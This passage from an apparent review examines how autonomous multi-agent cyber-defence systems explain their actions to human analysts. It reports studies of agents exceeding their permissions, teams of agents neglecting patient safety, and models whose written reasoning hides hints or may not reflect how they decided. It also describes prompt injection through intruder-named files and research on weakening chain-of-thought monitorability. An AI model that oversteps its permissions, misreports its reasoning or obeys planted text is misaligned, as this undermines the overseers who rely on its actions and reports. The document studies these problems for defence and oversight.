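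These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The researchers mostly chose small models to save time, and far stronger ones have appeared since. Each experiment also had only two episodes. KEEP had trained on the simulator's reward, while the language models' prompt deliberately didn't mention a reward or a simulation. The prompt may also have disadvantaged GPT-4o-mini, because in an earlier test with a single language-model defender, assigning a role helped two models but hurt this one.

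| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

The researchers examined one episode in which a defender running o3-mini worked with four KEEP defenders. They grouped the 499 reasons the o3-mini defender gave by similar wording. The largest group, with 202 reasons, was about checking hosts and placing decoys when nothing looked suspicious. The other groups were about responding to repeated connections or to warnings from other defenders (103), checking that decoys were in place (101), and finding out why an action had failed (93). The researchers concluded that the agent followed a structured defensive strategy.

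They also found that the agent sometimes wrongly attributed defender 3's message to defender 4, and sometimes changed the meaning of an action. Some of its stated reasons may be for actions that never took place. The prompt did not offer "Sleep" as an option, so the agent had to choose an action even while it was busy, and Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 discards actions chosen at such times.

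Grouping the reasons shows what the agent wrote about, but not whether those reasons led to its actions. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before it, so a reason written after an action cannot have influenced that action. If the designer asks for the reason first, it can influence the action, but it may not.

Other designs give the job of explaining to a separate agent. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, propose a system for security operations in which separate agents detect anomalies, form hypotheses, add context, explain, and apply policy. If somebody logs in from an unusual place, one agent suggests that the account was stolen or that the user is on a business trip, and another looks up the user's past behaviour. A "judgement" agent then decides whether the evidence and the explanation are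 good enough for the system to act alone or a person should decide. Kojukhov and Bovshover report, on two standard intrusion-detection datasets, higher accuracy on noisy data and fewer false alarms than with simpler systems. An inadequate explanation can stop an action in this design, which is an advantage over explaining the action afterwards. But a plausible explanation could pass even if it had nothing to do with why the other agents suspected the login.

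### Models that only advise during training

A language model can also help train a defender without defending a network itself. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) use one this way because they consider language models too slow and too hard to trust for live decisions. The defender learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After every ten rounds of practice, the software gives the language model up to 20 recent situations in which an intruder had just spread to a new host. The model recommends an action for each host, such as analysing or restoring it. If the defender chooses that action or a related one in such a situation, it receives a bonus of at most 0.01 points.

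The table gives the average reward at the end of training.

| Challenge and attacker | PPO alone | PPO with advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice helped more early in training. A third of the way through training on CAGE 2, the defender scored −61.3 against B-line with the advice and −89.7 without it.

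The finished defender is an ordinary trained policy that outputs only actions. The language model's advice slightly changed the defender's rewards during training, but the defender never received the advice itself, so presenting that advice as its reasons would be wrong. Some bonuses did not come from the advice. If the language model failed to mention a host to which an intruder had just spread, the software by default gave the full bonus for restoring that host.

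### How well agents keep to a role in a prompt

A role in a prompt makes some actions more likely, whereas a mask that enforces a role removes the forbidden actions. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, measured how often language-model agents stepped outside the roles in their prompts, which they call role drift. For example, a verifier might start planning, or an executor might make an unapproved change.

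Their system, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), checks each message before the other agents receive it. It calculates a drift score with four parts:

E = α × (distance from the agent's own role) + β × (overlap with other roles) + γ × (kinds of statement the role may not make) + δ × (broken rules)

In a pilot study, α and β were 1, γ was 0.5 and δ was 0.75. Messages that kept to the role averaged 0.36, and messages that did not averaged

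0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 = 1.47.

ATC has a model use the results to rewrite the message to fit the role, then checks the new version. The next table shows results on a benchmark of office workflows in which agents have different permissions. Each cell gives the share of turns in which agents kept to their roles, followed by the share of tasks the team completed.

| Team | Roles in prompts only | Fixed order of work | ATC |
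|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 72.6%, 61.3% | 82.6%, 68.1% | 91.8%, 74.6% |
| Ten agents, several models | 69.7%, 60.5% | 80.4%, 67.5% | 92.7%, 75.8% |
| Twelve agents, at least five model families | 67.4%, 59.2% | 78.2%, 66.8% | 93.5%, 76.4% |

With prompts alone, agents left their roles in about 30 per cent of turns, so "B blocked the traffic because it is the gatekeeper" would be a weak explanation for such a team. With ATC, agents still left their roles in 6 to 8 per cent of turns. Some of the improvement in completed tasks may have come from giving agents a second attempt at each message.

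If ATC changes B's message, the reason given in it may come from the model that rewrote it rather than from B, so the analyst needs both the original and the rewritten version.

Agents also exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, such as drafting an email to a customer. Each task had a permitted way to finish it and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's permissions, such as searching a manager's mailbox. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 per cent of tasks, but only 40 per cent without overstepping. The model with the lowest overstepping rate, 3 per cent, completed just 27 per cent of tasks, so it may have been too weak to overstep more often.

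Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Some of the limits were unwritten professional norms, which are easier to miss than clear rules. But for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without breaking any limit, so most tasks did not force the agents to overstep.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

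Agents can also cause harm by sticking too closely to their roles. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each setup about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to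 accept.

Teams accepted more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

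Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the harm when they did notice. The researchers calculated how much of each setup's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours could account for.

| Setup | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing |
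|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, to set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable approach, though in the recommender task, teams of Opus 4.6 agents with both were still 8 points behind a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility.

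The percentages in the last column may be too high. Another Claude model read the transcripts, with access to the outcome of each run, and recorded whether the agents had tested, noticed or fixed anything. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced what it looked for. The three behaviours also accounted for less of the gap in the recommender task. The study did not include cyber defence or models from other companies.

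The malware incident has the kind of gap Srinivasan and colleagues describe. While B blocks the office, the drones get their route updates from a field laptop, which no agent's role covers. If the laptop fails, all three agents can carry out their roles perfectly while the drones fly on old routes, and a log of roles and missions would contain no violation.

The designer could use MOISE+ to add an "incident lead" with an obligation to pursue the team's overall goal and authority over the other three agents. The lead would then be acting within its role if it ordered B to reopen the traffic early, and the analyst would know which agent should have noticed the failed laptop. However, the lead would need much more information than CAGE 4's eight-bit messages can carry, and an intruder who misled it could misdirect the whole team.

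### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is usually much longer than the one-sentence reason in a defender's reply. Researchers have several ways to test its faithfulness.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign that the reasoning is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Add a clue to the prompt that sways the answer | The reasoning does not mention the clue |
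| Early answer | Stop the reasoning partway and ask for the answer | The answer is the same as with the full reasoning |
| Removed step | Delete part of the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Inserted error | Put a mistake into the reasoning | The answer ignores the mistake |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that had used a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. It also reports that the role of written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue appears. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it gives an incomplete account, but the rest of its reasoning may still have affected its answer.

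In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning for one decision in a simple grid world and inserted it into the agent's reasoning for another. When they then made the agent choose immediately, its action followed the inserted text. Written reasoning can therefore direct an action, even though changes in the agent's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the action it preferred.

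*Therefore I am. I Think (2026)* uses probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity, to detect a decision to call a tool. It then suppresses or inserts the signal for that decision and examines how the reasoning changes. If the model has already decided before it writes anything, the text that follows may only justify the decision.

Replaying a decision without the warning can also test the reasons that language-model defenders state. Suppose B, now a language-model agent, writes that it blocked the office "because A reported malware". If B blocks the office in 19 of 20 runs with the warning and 18 of 20 without it, the warning made little difference, however sensible the reason sounds. If B blocks it in 19 runs with the warning and only 2 without, the warning probably did matter, as B stated, though something else in the prompt may have mattered too.

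No test of written reasoning can reveal steps that a model never wrote down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better before further training were also better at solving problems without writing, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

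The trend extends beyond written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from tests at Britain's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make agents possible to oversee are weakening. Training can partly counter this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning that reveals more about their answers. This made the reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

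A defender's decisions are often simple. A strong model may be able to choose between blocking traffic and checking a server without writing out any steps, so the log may include a reason only because the prompt required one.

### Text that an attacker can write

Intruders write some of the text that a language-model defender reads. They choose the names of their files and accounts, and a server may record whatever text they send to it. The model receives this text in the same prompt as its role and instructions, and nothing in the model strictly separates evidence from orders. An intruder could therefore name a malicious program so that it looks like an approved backup. The defender might then leave the program's traffic open and give the reason as "this is scheduled maintenance".

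That reason could be faithful, because the planted name led B to leave the traffic open. But it is still false about the network, so testing only for faithfulness would not protect the analyst.

Text can influence an agent without giving it an instruction. In the tasks by Cao and colleagues, permitted tool calls returned realistic remarks that made an unauthorised next step seem natural but didn't tell the agent to take it. They distinguish this from an attack because nobody was trying to deceive the agents. But an intruder who can write to a log could add similar remarks.

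CAGE 4 does not test for this danger. Software writes each defender's prompt from the simulator's data, and the simulated attacker can only choose from a list of actions, so it cannot add a misleading sentence to the prompt. A defender that does well there may still be easy to mislead on a real network. Engineers can reduce the risk by labelling the source of each piece of text and by having separate software check permissions, so that text in a log cannot give an agent new ones.

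### What a trustworthy record would hold

The analyst needs a record that does not depend on the model's own explanation. For B's block in the malware incident, the record could look like this.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The exact prompt, with the source and time of each item | A's warning; traffic figures from B's firewall |
| Role | The role the agent held at that moment | Gatekeeper |
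| Mission | The mission and the goal that was due | Contain; block office traffic |
| Authority | The rule that allowed the action, and who can overrule it | The gatekeeper must help to contain intruders at all hours; the analyst can lift the block |
| Action | What the agent ordered and what the network carried out | B ordered the block and the firewall applied it |
| Outcome | What changed afterwards, including any harm | Office traffic stopped reaching the servers; route updates from the office stopped too |

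The software around the model should fill in these fields from its own data. If the model filled in "authority" itself, it could enter a permission it did not have. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how limits weaken as agents pass on work or summarise it. For instance, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit it. A record that refers to the original rule would make such a change visible.

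The record should also include the model's stated reason, labelled as the model's own, so that the analyst can compare it with the evidence. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) criticises existing methods for not checking whether each step of an agent's reasoning is supported by the evidence available at the time. With the prompt on file, a program could check this for B and would catch a mistake such as attributing defender 3's message to defender 4. It would not catch a reason that cites real evidence that played no part in the decision. To catch that, an engineer has to replay the decision, so the record must also include the model's version and settings. The engineer can no longer replay it if the model runs on another company's servers and that company withdraws it.

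Five defenders acting over 500 steps would produce 2,500 such records in a single CAGE 4 episode, far too many for an analyst to read. Software could first show the analyst the records in which an action fell outside the agent's role, the network did not carry out the order, or the stated reason cited something not in the prompt.

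## How explanations change what analysts decide

A record of an agent's role, mission and evidence is useful only if it helps an analyst make better decisions. A good explanation should help her predict what the agent will do next, notice when it has done something wrong, overrule it in time, and trust it no more than it deserves. An explanation can help with one of these but not another. For example, it might help her notice that agent B was wrong to restore the login server, but only after the restoration has locked everybody out.

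### Why feeling informed is a poor measure

Researchers often ask people to rate how clear an explanation was or how much they trust the system, but these ratings can differ sharply from how well people perform. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared all-human teams, mixed teams and teams made up only of AI agents. The all-human teams reported the strongest sense of shared understanding, and the mixed teams' ratings were 58 per cent lower. Yet the all-human teams performed worst and the AI-only teams best. That experiment did not test explanations, but the summaries from Hasse diagrams produced a similar mismatch. They improved people's answers but hardly changed their ratings.

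More trust is not always better either. Suppose 80 of B's last 100 actions were right and 20 were wrong. Two rates describe how well an analyst supervised it:

over-reliance = wrong actions she accepted / all wrong actions

under-reliance = right actions she overruled / all right actions

If she accepts everything, her over-reliance is 100 per cent, although she agrees with the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. An explanation that merely makes B sound convincing will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's advice more often without making the person and the AI together more accurate than either alone. In another experiment it cites, showing the AI's confidence helped people when that confidence was accurate and harmed them when it was not.

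Asking people to predict an agent's next action is a better test, because their answers are either right or wrong. Predictability also seems to matter in practice. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), people worked with software agents on a real-time aiming task, and more predictable agents improved trust, performance and mental workload. However, the study varied the agents' behaviour, not how it was explained.

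### Four ways to explain an alert

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) is the most relevant study with security analysts. Half of its 24 participants were security analysts, and half were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged whether 16 simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with an AI recommending an answer for each. They saw four alerts with each of four styles of explanation, and the order of the styles varied between participants. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

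The four styles were:

- a confidence display, with bars and shading to show how likely the AI considered its answer;
- a written reason of two or three sentences, going from an observation to a conclusion;
- a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats, and sometimes had sliders for trying other values;
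- a hybrid, which showed the confidence display first and a written reason if the participant asked for it.

| Measure | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
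| Decisions changed after reading the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Hybrid and counterfactual explanations both led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two styles. The difference between them was not significant, but counterfactual explanations took significantly more work. One participant nevertheless called counterfactuals "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model".

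These percentages come from only 96 decisions per explanation style, so the hybrid's lead over the confidence display is about 16 decisions, or less than one alert per person. Rajhans therefore advises caution and calls for larger studies in working security centres. The study also had no condition in which participants received a recommendation without an explanation, so it can show that some styles worked better than others, but not that any worked better than no explanation.

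The trust scores are harder to interpret. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. To measure calibration, the study would have had to report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. Rajhans also describes the hybrid's changed decisions as "justified", although the paper's definition counts every change, even from a right answer to a wrong one.

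Rajhans also reports that novices trusted the written reasons too much. They read these quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and trust scores varied more with this style. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for students and analysts, so the size of the problem is unknown. Rajhans recommends showing junior analysts a written reason first and a counterfactual only if they want more detail. If the finding is right, this recommendation is odd, because it gives written reasons to the people most likely to be persuaded by their fluency.

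Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and based some of the alerts on internal threat data. Independent researchers should repeat the study with other data. For autonomous defence, a more important limit is that the AI only gave advice. Nothing happened on a network while participants thought, so the study does not show whether they would have caught an agent that had already disconnected an office.

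### When advice is wrong

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested over-reliance more directly. The researchers asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice with plausible justifications, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

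Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Participants were most suspicious of bad advice on encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with what they already believed. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once because its justification, that one program might catch what another missed, matched their own assumptions.

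The study probably overstates how much participants trusted the chatbot. They believed they were testing a new product, could not search the internet, and were told to complete tasks using its advice. As the paper's title suggests, some may have followed advice they knew was wrong. But an analyst may also feel pressure to accept what an official system recommends. If her employer has told her that the gatekeeper is supposed to block traffic, "B blocked the traffic because it is the gatekeeper" may persuade her for the same reason that the antivirus advice persuaded Lit and colleagues' participants.

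*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts affected whether people in a simulated security centre relied on an AI too much or remained sceptical. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that repeated exposure to confident suggestions may, over time, make people's decisions more alike and erode their independent knowledge. An analyst who has agreed with B for a year may then be less able to recognise its mistakes, even if B's explanations were always good.

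One response is to give people evidence without a recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information an analyst should consult about an alert and shows evidence for and against each possible classification. In a test with 13 people who were not security experts, the assistant raised accuracy by 21.1 per cent and reduced the time per alert by 24 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from the assistant selecting the right information rather than from how it presented the evidence.

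For B's block, such a display might list A's warning and the traffic surge as evidence of malware, and a backup scheduled for the same hour as evidence against it. This would help the analyst decide whether the block was wise, but it would not show why B acted, because it describes the state of the network and not B's policy.

### Experiments with people and defence agents

Aref and colleagues recruited 80 software and IT services workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to defend a simulated cloud network against an attacker that used reinforcement learning. In each of 40 rounds, the participant chose one of six nodes to defend while the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded only if the two choices differed.

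All participants saw a table of payoffs and the result of each round. Half of them also saw a number on each network connection, which combined a prediction of the attacker's choice with the likelihood that an attack would spread along that connection. The game did not recommend a node, and nobody received an explanation of what the numbers implied.

Participants with the forecasts protected 85.9 per cent of the data on average, and those without protected 85.3 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). But there was little room for improvement, because the attacker could compromise only one node per round. Even a defender choosing at random against an attacker that also chose at random would protect 86.1 per cent on average. About two thirds of the real attacker's moves were random in the first ten rounds, so there was little to forecast. In the last ten, only 8 per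 cent were random, and the forecasts were associated with a slightly larger but still uncertain gain of 1.5 percentage points.

Participants who saw the forecasts finished faster, in an average of 378 seconds compared with 460 for those who didn't. They may have used the forecasts to concentrate on the right nodes or followed them without thinking. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this by occasionally showing false forecasts, since protection would then fall among people who followed them blindly. Participants also chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

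Human participants with forecasts chose the same node again 36 per cent of the time after a successful defence, but only 13 per cent of the time after a failure. The automated defenders tested in the same game showed no such pattern. An analyst supervising an agent might react to recent results in the same way, so she may overrule a sound policy after one bad result or leave a poor one alone after a lucky success. An explanation that includes how often similar actions have worked might counter this tendency, though the study didn't test that.

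The person in this game defended alone, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also built agents to work with people. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compares human defenders with a model based on a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Both played the same scenario, adapted from a CAGE challenge, and made similar decisions against two kinds of attacker. A later study by the same group, listed in the newsletter of the university's Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory (DDMLab, 2025), evaluates cognitive agents of this kind as members of human-autonomy defence teams.

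An agent that decides much like a person may be easier for an analyst to predict. It may also share her blind spots, in which case the mistakes they cause would seem reasonable to her. To measure how explanations affect such a team, researchers would have to keep the agent's behaviour the same and vary only what they tell the analyst about it.

A test at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn came closer to real operations. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave a prototype AICA agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. Each team had to monitor a simulated power network while pursuing its own objectives and obstructing the other teams. The researchers measured how long the systems kept running and collected the teams' own reports. They concluded that the prototype needed better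 automated responses and better interaction with operators.

A test with only six teams provides weak evidence. Even if the agent had no effect, the three teams that had it would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the top three places. The experiment also compared teams with and without an agent, so it could not separate the benefit of having the agent from the benefit of understanding it.

### Britain's defence research programme

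Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ran from March 2022 to March 2025, studied explanations of teams more directly. The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, funded it, and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the research. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a project on explaining teams of defenders trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its researchers divided explanations into what happened, when, where, why and how. To answer "why", they used replays of the scenario, Shapley values and a breakdown of the reward.

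They built one view for following an incident step by step and another for reviewing it afterwards, and concluded that the two need different designs. In user evaluations, they found that people also needed to see an action's context and possible remedies. For B's block, the context might be the office's loss of access to the servers, and a remedy might be to reopen the connection for route updates only.

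Revell also stresses judging the quality of an explanation separately from the quality of the agent. Another ARCD project produced a clear, user-friendly interface for a model that looked for malicious insiders, but the model was poor at identifying them. Users who rated only the interface might have approved of the whole system. A third project examined how attackers could use a model's explanations to reconstruct its training data, which is a reason to restrict access to the explanations.

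Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) reports that the programme built prototypes for human-machine cooperation and evaluated them with military users. The aim was to explore how different modes of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption. The article gives no results. Encouraging adoption differs from helping users reject an agent's bad decisions, so it would be useful to know how often the users overruled the prototypes and whether they were right to.

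### Matching autonomy to human oversight

Most organisations still keep people closely involved in defence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that defensive systems built on language models were spread across levels 0 to 2 of its autonomy scale, where level 0 systems only make recommendations. Few reached level 3, where most offensive systems were, and defensive systems were much more likely to require a person's approval.

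*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate scale for deciding how much autonomy each task should have.

| Level | What the system does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatic | Handles every alert and response |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Makes each decision |
| 2 | Handles routine steps and prepares responses | Approves critical actions |
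| 3 | Carries out defined tasks by itself | Supervises and handles exceptions |
| 4 | Manages almost the whole response | Audits it and sets policy |

They calculate autonomy, A, from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analyst's trust T, all between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Human involvement is 1 − A. Trust depends on how explainable the system is (E), its past performance (P) and its uncertainty (U):

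T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

The λs and αs are weights, and the αs add up to 1. The formulas sensibly give the system less freedom when a task is complex or risky. But they also allow a better explanation to reduce human control even if the agent has not improved.

Suppose B's task has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, with both λs at 0.5. Its past performance and uncertainty are both 0.5, and the three αs are equal. If explainability is 0.2, trust is 0.4 and autonomy is 0.58, which is level 2. If a new interface raises explainability to 0.8, trust rises to 0.6 and autonomy to 0.72, which is level 3. B would no longer need approval for critical actions, although it makes as many mistakes as before. A good explanation might even show that B should have less autonomy, but the formula can't account for this. It would be safer to require explainability before granting autonomy that performance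 has already justified.

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated security centre. The example shows how the levels might work in practice, but not whether the formulas choose the right level for a task. Yaich and colleagues also connect levels of autonomy to roles. They propose four kinds of agent, called Assistant, Auto-Pilot, Companion and Operator, and a new function in the security centre to supervise and configure them. Of these schemes, only ARCD has prototypes that are reported to have been evaluated with military users.

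### Too little time to approve each action

Human approval works badly when agents act within seconds. In Rajhans's study, participants took 19 seconds per alert with the hybrid explanation. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. At 19 seconds each, reviewing them all would take almost 24 hours of uninterrupted work. If five agents each acted every ten seconds, they would take 30 actions a minute, and one analyst could judge about three of them.

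The gap was even wider in the game by Aref and colleagues, where people took 9 to 12 seconds per round on average and the automated defenders finished all 40 rounds in less than a tenth of a second. The agents would be slower on a real network because restoring a machine takes time, but the analyst would also have more to read.

Adding agents makes supervision harder. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of human-agent teams outside cyber defence, reviews evidence that people tend to lose track of the situation and miss targets as the number of automated systems they monitor increases. In one simulated mission, a single operator controlling four vehicles was overloaded most of the time.

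Approval still makes sense where a delay would do little harm and a mistake would be hard to undo. If B proposes wiping a server that it has already isolated, waiting 20 seconds will probably be harmless, and the analyst may save data that nobody could recover after the wipe. But 20 seconds may be too long to wait before blocking traffic that is spreading malware, and the analyst can lift that block later. The designer could therefore let B block traffic immediately for up to ten minutes but require approval for a longer block or for wiping a server.

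For most actions, an explanation helps the analyst decide afterwards whether to reverse what the agent did and whether to change what it may do next time. If a review shows that B often blocks the office because of harmless backups, she could limit its blocks during backup hours instead of trying to catch each mistaken block. To support a change like this, an explanation has to cover how B behaves across many incidents, because a convincing account of a single block could lead her to write a rule that does harm in the next incident.

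### A trial of role-and-mission explanations

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether analysts make better decisions when given explanations of a defence team's roles and missions. ARCD's work on explaining teams comes closest, but Revell does not report such a comparison. CAGE 4 would be a suitable setting for the experiment, using working analysts and recorded incidents so that every analyst sees the same agent behaviour.

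The trial could have four groups, each receiving a little more than the one before.

| Group | What the analysts receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | A log of what each agent observed and did |
| 2 | The log and the inputs that most affected each action |
| 3 | All of that, with each agent's role, mission and objective |
| 4 | All of that, with the result of replaying the action without its supposed cause |

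Each analyst should stay in one group, because an analyst who has learned that B is the gatekeeper can't forget it when she returns to the plain log. In Rajhans's study, each participant could try every style because a confidence bar on one alert reveals little about the next. The groups also need equal time to study the incident, since longer explanations could otherwise help simply by making people study it for longer.

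Most incidents should contain no mistake, so that analysts cannot do well by overruling everything. The rest should include some faults that an explanation of purpose might help analysts notice and some that it might hide.

| Planted fault | Likely effect of explaining roles and missions |
|---|---|
| B restores its server without checking it | Helps, because the role requires a check first |
| B reopens traffic before A has cleaned the PC | Helps, because the plan puts reopening last |
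| B cuts off the office at noon after a false alarm | May do harm, because B acted within its role |
| The field laptop fails and no agent responds | May do harm, because every agent seems to have done its job |
| The explanation cites A's warning, but B responded only to a traffic surge | Does harm unless the analyst also sees the replay |

If the trial contained only the first two faults, the new explanations would almost certainly look good.

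The software would pause at several points for analysts to predict what each agent will do next, both in the actual incident and in altered versions, such as one without A's warning. Engineers could find the correct answers by running these situations in the simulator. The analysts would then see the next action and decide whether to accept or overrule it. Researchers should count separately the wrong actions analysts accept and the right ones they overrule. If ten of 40 incidents were faulty, an analyst who never intervened would be right 75 per cent of the time but catch none of the faults. Researchers should also record whether each correction came before the damage was done.

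Evaluators could measure calibration by asking each analyst for the probability, p, that an action was right. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all actions, where o is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure that a wrong action was right adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one who is 60 per cent sure adds 0.36. A questionnaire about trust could accompany this score but should not replace it.

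Recruiting enough analysts would be difficult. Aref and colleagues estimate that a follow-up to their game would need about 175 professionals per group to detect a fairly small effect. Their own study had 40 people per group and could reliably detect only effects about twice as large. A first trial could therefore recruit from several organisations and compare just groups 2 and 3, which differ only in whether analysts learn the agents' roles, missions and objectives.

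A second part of the trial could test whether explanations help analysts review incidents. After studying a set of incidents, each analyst would write limits for the agents, such as how long B may block traffic without approval. Engineers would then run the agents under those limits against attacks the analyst had not seen, and count compromised machines, minutes of lost service and interruptions to the drones' contact with their operators. Nobody would have to keep up with the agents during these runs, and engineers could test the same limits against hundreds of simulated attacks.
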